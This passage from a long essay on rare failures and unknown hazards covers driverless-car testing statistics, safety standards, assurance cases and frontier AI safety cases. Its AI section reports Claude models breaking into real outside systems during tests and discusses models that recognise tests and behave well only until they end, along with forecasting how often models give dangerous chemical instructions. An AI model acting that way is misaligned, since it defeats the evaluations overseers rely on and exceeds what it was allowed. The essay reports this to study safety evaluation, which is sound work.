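An error of one or two percentage points matters a great deal when the missing mass is tiny. The estimate is zero when every kind in the log has appeared at least twice, but a kind that accounts for 1 in 1,000 surprises has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 1,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the probabilities, no method can reliably keep its error small relative to the missing mass.

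### A record without failures

A run of trials without a failure can still give an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np = ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were higher, a run of n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

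If a robot makes 1,000 cups of tea without a mishap, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would have to make about three million cups without a mishap. A single failure in n cups raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated that driverless cars would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They expected this to take test fleets tens or even hundreds of years, and concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

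The 3/n bound gives the lower end of that range. US traffic causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show it does no worse.

The upper end comes from trying to detect small improvements. Over 10 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 100 deaths, and cars that were 20 per cent safer would cause about 80. Counts of that size vary by nine or ten through chance alone, so 10 billion miles would be barely enough to tell the two apart. By the same reasoning, detecting a 5 per cent improvement would take about 160 billion miles.

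Measuring more common events takes far less driving. The software engineer Peter Bishop read one of RAND's graphs as showing that a million miles would be enough to compare crashes of all kinds, which 100 cars could cover in a year. Thomas's reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), added the condition that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

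Driverless cars have since covered much of the distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
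| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row works out to about three Waymo crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Even if Waymo's true average over that distance were eight such crashes, it would have had three or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Such studies depend on companies' cooperation because, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out, American companies have to report crashes but not mileage.

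Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes statistically. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate. Kalra and Paddock were too pessimistic about how soon anyone would drive this far, but their main conclusion has held up, because most of the evidence came from cars that were already carrying passengers.

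*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who later reworked the RAND calculation, objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a vehicle without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the car that started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other car. Such evidence reduces the distance a fleet has to drive, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. The simulations also covered only kinds of crash that had already happened.

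### One failure in a billion hours

Safety-critical software in aircraft has to meet a much stricter target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

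By the 3/n bound, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The target for driverless cars, one death per 100 million miles, is one per four million hours at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's entire driverless mileage comes to about 11 million hours at that speed. Driverless cars can feasibly be tested against their target largely because people accept much more risk on the road than in the air.

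In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year for a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but they thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

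Littlewood and Strigini also found that, for an observer with no prior opinion about a program who has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent. Testing can't support a claim about a period much longer than the test unless the observer has other strong reasons for confidence.

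Another approach is to repair each fault that testing uncovers and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

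Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each repair tends to improve reliability less than the one before. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also reduce reliability by introducing a new fault that nobody has tested for.

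Such reliability may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew how reliable the switches were only because many copies had been in use for years.

### Koopman's two fleets

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer, used a simple calculation to show why a long test may leave a fleet almost as unsafe as before (Koopman, 2018). He imagines two cases, which can be pictured as two fleets. Each fleet meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and drives a billion test miles. Engineers then fix every kind of surprise they have found.

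| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds found | all 100, about ten times each | about 1,000, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

Fleet B's engineers do ten times as much repair work as Fleet A's and get a 1 per cent improvement. To halve their rate of surprises, they would have to drive about 69 billion miles. A distribution like Fleet B's has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds of event make up a large share of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail could make any simple process of driving until something fails and then fixing it ineffective.

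Both fleets have the same number of surprises, but their Good-Turing estimates differ. The estimated missing mass is close to zero for Fleet A, because almost no kinds appear only once in its log, and about 99 per cent for Fleet B, where nearly every kind appears once. An operator with a good log can therefore find out which fleet its own cars resemble more before spending years on repairs.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, and nobody can settle by argument whether the tail is heavy for all roads. The very rare software faults that Littlewood and Strigini cite suggest that heavy tails do occur.

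The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If an engineer records a child in a yellow raincoat and a child in a green one as different surprises, and does the same for every other detail, each event is unique and the missing mass is always 100 per cent. But children in raincoats should count as one kind if one repair deals with all of them. If engineers could sort Fleet B's 100,000 surprises into 100 groups and fix a whole group at a time, Fleet B would be in the same position as Fleet A. Koopman agrees that generalising from observed cases to wider classes will help. Somebody still has to choose the categories, as with Fodor's fridgeons, and the estimate's usefulness depends on that choice.

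### Rare behaviour in language models

Suppose a company sends a language model 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions, and it refuses them all. The company can conclude from the 3/n bound that the model complies with fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such requests. If people later send a million, the model could still give up to about 3,000 dangerous answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A language model's output is partly random, so a request it usually refuses may occasionally get an answer. A request that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly appear safe in an ordinary test, but measuring its elicitation probability reveals the risk.

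"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the highest elicitation probability in a batch of requests, meaning the chance that the most effective request produces the behavior, tends to grow predictably with the size of the batch. If p is that probability, −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most effective of 100 requests produces the behavior one time in a million, and the most effective of 1,000 does so one time in 100,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83. Applying the same factor twice more gives 9.6 for 10,000 requests and 8.0 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 3,000. The real method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test.

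Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most effective ones. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence.

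A forecast that is only accurate to within a factor of ten is still useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release. The method's main limitation is that somebody has to name the behaviour first. For instance, the researchers detected instructions for making chlorine gas by looking for the word "bleach". The method therefore forecasts known unknowns, whereas the Good-Turing estimate also covers kinds of event that nobody has named.

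The Good-Turing estimate also helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* apply it to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose one in five birthday mentions in a model's training text is the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about a fifth of the birthday mentions in similar new text will be for people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A model that always names a date has to guess these and will nearly always be wrong, so it will make mistakes on about 20 per cent of birthdays.

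More data of the same kind prevents these mistakes only to the extent that it reduces the share of facts that appear once. The model can also avoid them by replying "I don't know", and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the estimate to cover such replies. A model that can reply this way in effect makes an open-world assumption instead of the closed-world one that every question has an answer on its list.

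### When past records mislead

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Waymo's figures come from cities with little snow and exclude freeways, so 271 million miles are little help in estimating the risk of driving on a freeway in a blizzard. The figures also combine many versions of the software, because separating them would leave too few miles for each. The forecasts for language models assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, but people who want dangerous answers change their approach when one fails. At Thule, no log from before Sputnik could have included a satellite echo.

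Another assumption is that the trials are independent. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, but a thousand cars running the same software may all make the same mistake at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that puts out every traffic light in a city. If 98 per cent of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same moment, perhaps just after an earthquake. Statistically, a thousand cars in the same power cut are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

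Someone also has to recognise each surprise as a surprise. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must judge whether every output is correct, which can take much longer than running the program. The insect classifier that confidently mistakes twigs for stoneflies adds nothing to a log of surprises, however many twigs it is shown, so an operator who relies on that log will calculate a missing mass of zero. The 3/n bound also depends on the closed-world assumption, because an operator who uses it has to treat a failure that nobody recorded as one that didn't happen.

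### Frequency and severity

Even an accurate rate doesn't measure how bad a new surprise will be. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" partly addresses this by including deaths. Without them, a car whose crashes killed people instead of seriously injuring them would look safer. But the category sorts crashes by outcome, so Waymo can apply it only after a crash.

The difference in cost can easily matter more than the rate. In the earlier log, 4 per cent of surprises are of a new kind. If familiar surprises cost the operator $1,000 on average and new kinds cost the same, new kinds account for 4 per cent of the expected cost. If new kinds cost $1 million each instead, they account for about 98 per cent, even though the operator's log would be identical.

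## How do engineers argue for safety against hazards they have not thought of?

Testing alone can't show that a system is safe from hazards nobody has encountered, so engineers also base their safety argument on how they designed the system, where people may use it, and what it does when something goes wrong. The car industry has written much of this practice into standards.

### Known and unknown scenarios

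The established standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car, such as a broken sensor. But a car can also be dangerous when every part works, just as the radars at Thule met every specification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which sets out a complete safety argument for a pedestrian braking system, points out that a car can meet the standard and still perceive its surroundings too poorly to be safe.

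The international standards body ISO published ISO 21448 (2022) to deal with such weaknesses. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides them into incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A triggering condition is the circumstance that makes a weakness dangerous. For example, if low sun dazzles a car's camera, the camera has a technical limitation and the low sun is the triggering condition.

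The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. A scenario is hazardous if it causes the car to behave dangerously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit treatment of area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, as what was original about the approach. The process, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes it, runs roughly as follows:

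1. Specify the car's design, its driving policy and the conditions in which it will drive.
2. Identify hazards, estimate how severe and how common they are and whether people could control them, and decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. Look for weaknesses and triggering conditions that could lead to those hazards.
4. Test the known hazardous scenarios.
5. Explore, to find hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed.
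6. Keep looking after the car is on the road, and feed what turns up back into the process.

If the risk is too high at any stage, the engineers change the design or restrict the car's use. Suppose a test car fails to recognise a person carrying a mattress. The scenario was in area 3 until the test and moves to area 2 once somebody records it. If the engineers then retrain the car and confirm that it stops, the scenario moves to area 1.

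*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives the two conditions for successful validation. The remaining risk must be below the agreed limit, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to particular road users. The second condition matters because a car could have an excellent average safety record and still fail to detect wheelchair users.

It is difficult to show that area 3 has become small enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure the number or likelihood of hazardous scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) adds that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, and that evidence on unknown scenarios has to come from statistical testing.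 Koopman's Fleet B could move a thousand scenarios out of area 3 and become only 1 per cent safer. The standard therefore gives engineers a disciplined way to search, but for the scenarios that remain unknown they still have to rely on statistics, despite their limits.

### Closing the world by contract

A company can reduce the range of situations its self-driving cars might meet by restricting where and when they drive. The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. A robotaxi company might specify the mapped streets of one city, speeds up to 40 miles an hour and no snow. It then argues that the car is safe under those conditions and promises not to run it under others.

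Like a database author's statement that one particular list is complete, this limits the closed-world assumption to a part of the world that people can study. Dietterich describes the usual design method as defining the domain, listing its known hazards, adding a safety margin around each, and then optimising the system's behaviour within those margins. He calls the result "robust yet fragile". The system copes well with the listed hazards, but optimising for cost or weight pushes the design close to the limits of what works, where a small unplanned change can cause a new kind of failure.

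The contract also depends on somebody noticing when the car has left its domain. A map shows when it crosses the city boundary, and a thermometer gives some warning of snow. But the company can only define the domain using variables it has thought of. If its definition covers weather, speed and road type, a dry city street with a person trapped under the car is inside the domain, because nothing in the definition excludes it.

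UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, deals more directly with surprises after release. Koopman did much of the drafting. A company that follows the standard has to write a full safety argument and consider long lists of things that have gone wrong or might. It also has to attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in its argument. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it is attached to is no longer valid.

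Suppose a company claims that its cars come within two metres of a pedestrian less than once in 100,000 miles. If they do so once in 20,000 miles, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to find out why and revise its argument. An indicator like this can reveal a cause that nobody listed, but only if that cause produces an effect that one of the claims mentions.

### Stopping without a diagnosis

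A driver who hears a strange engine noise can pull over without knowing the cause. Engineers design automated cars to do the same. When something seems wrong, the car falls back to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe.

A fallback provides a remedy for "anything else", which the leak term did not. The list of possible causes can be incomplete as long as the system notices that something is wrong and stopping is safe whatever the cause. Two accounts of real failures, one by investigators and one by the company itself, show how much depends on whether stopping is safe.

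On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise's directors, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the taxi's data. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. The taxi was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible after a minor scrape. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

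Cruise's fallback therefore required a diagnosis, because the software chose between staying still and pulling over by fitting the event into a list of collision types. The taxi finally stopped because it detected an imbalance among its wheels and shut down, a second fallback that did not depend on identifying what was wrong. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision.

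On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's taxis stalled at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for staff to confirm their decision first. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for a reply.

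Invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes half a minute to answer. Four people can handle those 400 requests an hour, and a cautious company might employ ten. If a power cut makes each car ask five times an hour, ten people can answer only 1,200 of the 4,000 requests, so the backlog grows by 2,800 an hour.

Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic lights, and asking for confirmation is a good fallback for one car. But they had not allowed for many cars asking at the same moment, the kind of common cause that Koopman warned about, using a power cut as his example. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation rule when its fleet was much smaller. An assumption can become false because the system has grown, even if nothing else has changed. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts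 so that they could proceed more decisively.

The fallback is still the best of the methods discussed so far for handling unlisted hazards, because engineers have to show that one response is safe instead of accounting for every possible cause. The two cases show that they must also list the conditions in which the response is safe, though that list should be much shorter than a list of causes.

### "All hazards have been identified"

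An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Many companies call it a safety case. It begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence such as a test result. The most common way to divide the main claim is by hazard. If H₁ to Hₙ are the hazards on the list, the argument has this form:

Controlled(H₁) ∧ … ∧ Controlled(Hₙ)

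∀h (Hazard(h) → h = H₁ ∨ … ∨ h = Hₙ)

∴ ∀h (Hazard(h) → Controlled(h))

Engineers argue that they have controlled every hazard on their list and that the list contains every hazard, so they have controlled every hazard. The argument is valid, and engineers can usually produce good evidence for the first premise. The second premise is Reiter's domain closure assumption, applied to hazards instead of people in a database.

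The evidence for the second line usually describes the search. Experienced people consulted accident records and asked what would happen if each component failed or did too much or too little, until they stopped finding new hazards. Concluding from this that no hazards remain is a form of negation as failure, and it is reliable only if the search would probably have found any remaining hazards.

A committee that expects a system to be safe may do a poor job of searching for hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

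### Defeaters

Engineers can look for reasons why their safety argument might be wrong, which philosophers call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a crash. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true. For example, if engineers learn that they ran all the braking tests on dry roads, they have no new reason to think the brakes fail in the wet, but the tests no longer support a claim about all weather conditions.

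Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, propose measuring confidence by the number of defeaters, or doubts about a claim, that engineers have ruled out. If engineers have identified 20 and eliminated 18, they write the result as 18|20. They don't treat it as a probability of 90 per cent, since the remaining two could be anything from trivial to fatal. The notation shows how many known defeaters remain, but the total leaves out any that nobody has thought of. A team that makes little effort to find defeaters might identify five, eliminate them all and get 5|5, which looks better than 18|20.

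*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets a more demanding standard. An assurance case should be indefeasible, which means that its authors have considered the possibilities so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. Each step should be deductive, as in the argument above, with a separate justification for any claim that the smaller claims together imply the larger one. "All hazards have been identified" then becomes an explicit claim that needs its own support and that reviewers can challenge, instead of an assumption implicit in the layout of a diagram.

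This standard requires a claim about all future information, which nobody can check. Engineers can discover that a case was defeasible when new information arrives, but they can't observe that no such information exists. Limiting the standard to *credible* information makes it achievable, but engineers can still overlook credible information. The moon's effect on the Thule radars would have been credible to anyone who thought of it, but a review by the same designers might have missed it.

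A defender of indefeasibility could reply, much as Schubert did about the causes of change, that people need practical certainty, not omniscience. Judges and doctors also have to decide when they have considered enough. Indefeasibility is a better stopping point than a high score or a long document because it directs attention to what might overturn the decision. I think that describes good reviewing, but it is advice about how to search, and the resulting confidence still depends on who searched.

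### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to borrow these methods. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Developers may have to start a new list of hazards with each model, whereas an aircraft's list stays useful for decades.

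OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection from research to public release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is a fallback like a car's, except that a paused training run doesn't block traffic. But a person or monitoring program still has to notice a reason to stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models breaking into real outside systems during tests set up on the mistaken assumption that there was no internet connection.

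Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published the most detailed argument of this kind. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and its argument rests on eight claims. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", treats the list of threats as complete.

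Anthropic supports Claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It judges that each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them is reasonable to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. Suppose four checks each miss a misaligned model one time in five. All four would miss it once in 625 times if their failures were independent, but one time in five if they all failed for the same reason.

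A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends could provide such a reason. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in March about an earlier Anthropic report, and Anthropic lists it among the new report's limitations. In assurance-case terms, this concern is an undercutting defeater that nobody has eliminated.

In October 2026, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have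 revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The doubt about the methods is the more serious criticism. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the methods would produce a verdict of "low" in 95 per cent of cases where the risk is low and 90 per cent of cases where it is high. A "low" verdict would then reduce the reader's estimate only to about 19 per cent. An assessment provides very little evidence, however long it is, if its verdict would probably be the same whether the risk was high or low.

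Limited capability is a good reason for confidence while it lasts, because a model that can't carry out harmful plans can't carry out the ones nobody has imagined either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

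Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. During those months, the earlier safety argument relied on a protection that was partly missing.

### Surprises and near misses

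If every safety argument may have a gap, much depends on how people respond to the first signs of one. In the 1980s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their examples included air traffic control, nuclear power plants and aircraft carrier flight decks.

Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists the common habits of high-reliability organizations. Staff assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has yet seen, which amounts to an open-world assumption about hazards. They treat every anomaly or near miss as a symptom of a problem, distrust simple explanations, keep a close watch on current operations and practise improvising. In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever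 their rank.

Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than accidents, but a machine may not recognise one. Dietterich imagines an automated car that must keep two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, so the car records a separation of more than two metres and detects no problem. To count this as a near miss, the car would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped. Dietterich defines a near miss generally as an event in which a slight change a few moments earlier would have led to a far worse outcome. Applying this definition requires a causal model of the people nearby.

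He graded AI on these skills, both by itself and in a team with people:

| Skill | AI alone | AI with people |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising a solution | F | D |

The grades predate agents such as GPT-5.5, which got round most of the unexpected obstacles in the terminal tests, so the F is out of date. The low marks for teams reflect accidents in which people misunderstood what a machine was doing. For example, before a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, the autopilot had been compensating for ice without the pilots' knowledge and then handed control back to them. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI without ensuring the organisation around it is highly reliable.

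Cruise is an example of the opposite. Quinn Emanuel found that staff knew within hours that the taxi had dragged the woman, but that the company failed to explain this clearly to regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision.

The evidence that these habits prevent accidents is weaker than their popularity suggests. The original researchers chose organisations with good records and described what they had in common. They had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits, or whether the good records were due more to generous budgets and well-understood technology. Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in extremely complex systems, whatever their managers do.

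Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At another airfield, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the aircraft in time, so supporters of either view can cite the case.

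Medicine offers better measurements, because hospitals that adopted ideas from this research count their deaths. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a smaller fall, from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, in 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists, and this difference could be due to chance. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements could have affected the results. Checklists also mainly guard against known hazards that busy people forget. No comparable trial has measured whether the habit of looking for unlisted hazards saves lives.

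## Is there a limit that no engineering removes?

A more careful search usually finds more hazards, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have given several reasons to doubt that enough care would eventually find them all. Some of their arguments hold up well, while others show a limit on only one way of building a model.

### What a proof of correctness covers

In 1985, Smith pointed out that computer scientists prove a program correct by comparing it with a specification. The specification describes what should happen, and the program sets out how to make it happen. Both rely on the same model, so the proof can't reveal anything the model leaves out.

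A program and its specification can agree and still both be wrong. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. A programmer proves that a program meets it, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The programmer meant to exclude 1 but left that condition out of the specification. Even with it added, the program might return −1 and −14. Smith wanted his colleagues to say that such proofs show "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

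Specifying a refrigerator is much harder. A buyer might ask for an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic metre and a limit on electricity use. A refrigerator that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door could still meet these requirements. The specification can also be too strict, because a customer who puts a running toaster inside could complain that the temperature is wrong. To exclude the toaster, the buyer has to describe how people use refrigerators, so the model starts to include the kitchen. Simulations don't help, because programmers build them from the same kind of model.

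The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made a similar point in 2020. The blogger egdaylight quotes her as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

Smith is right that no proof connects a model to the world, but people can connect them by testing. His example is a robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and uses force sensors to check whether the wheel is where its model puts it. Each grasp provides some evidence about the model, although such tests are subject to the statistical limits on rare failures.

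Proofs are also more useful than Smith's argument might suggest. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the revised thesis of a British research programme, cites a DARPA project that put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard. The verified parts withstood sustained attack by testers. A proof can remove a whole class of faults, leaving engineers to look for the rest in the model.

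### Why not model everything?

Dietterich gave two reasons in 2017 why nobody can build a complete model. One is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action or all its consequences, which are the qualification and ramification problems. The other comes from a rough rule in machine learning:

error rate ∝ model complexity / amount of training data

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 10,000 examples are enough to train a simple model of traffic. By this rule, a model 1,000 times as complex needs ten million examples to be equally accurate, and a model of everything would need far more than that. Dietterich concluded that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

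The argument about data is about the effort of gathering enough of it, and developers have since done a good deal of that work by training models on much of the internet. But more ordinary data adds few examples of very rare events, the problem that stalled Koopman's second fleet.

The argument about preconditions still stands, but it matters only where safe action needs a complete model, which it often doesn't. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the ball's contact with the bat's soft rubber. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people.

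Dietterich's example is living things, which survive even though any models they have are incomplete. People carry two copies of most of their genes, and many organisms have several chemical routes to the same vital molecule. A species that spreads over a wide area won't lose every member to one drought or fire. These safeguards work without anyone foreseeing the danger, but natural selection produced them through the deaths of organisms that lacked them, and engineers can't develop a safe aircraft that way.

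### Probabilities need a list

The statistician Leonard Savage met the same difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out a standard theory of rational choice. In his theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, the available acts and the result of each act in each state, then chooses the act with the best average result, weighting each state by its probability. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

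| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
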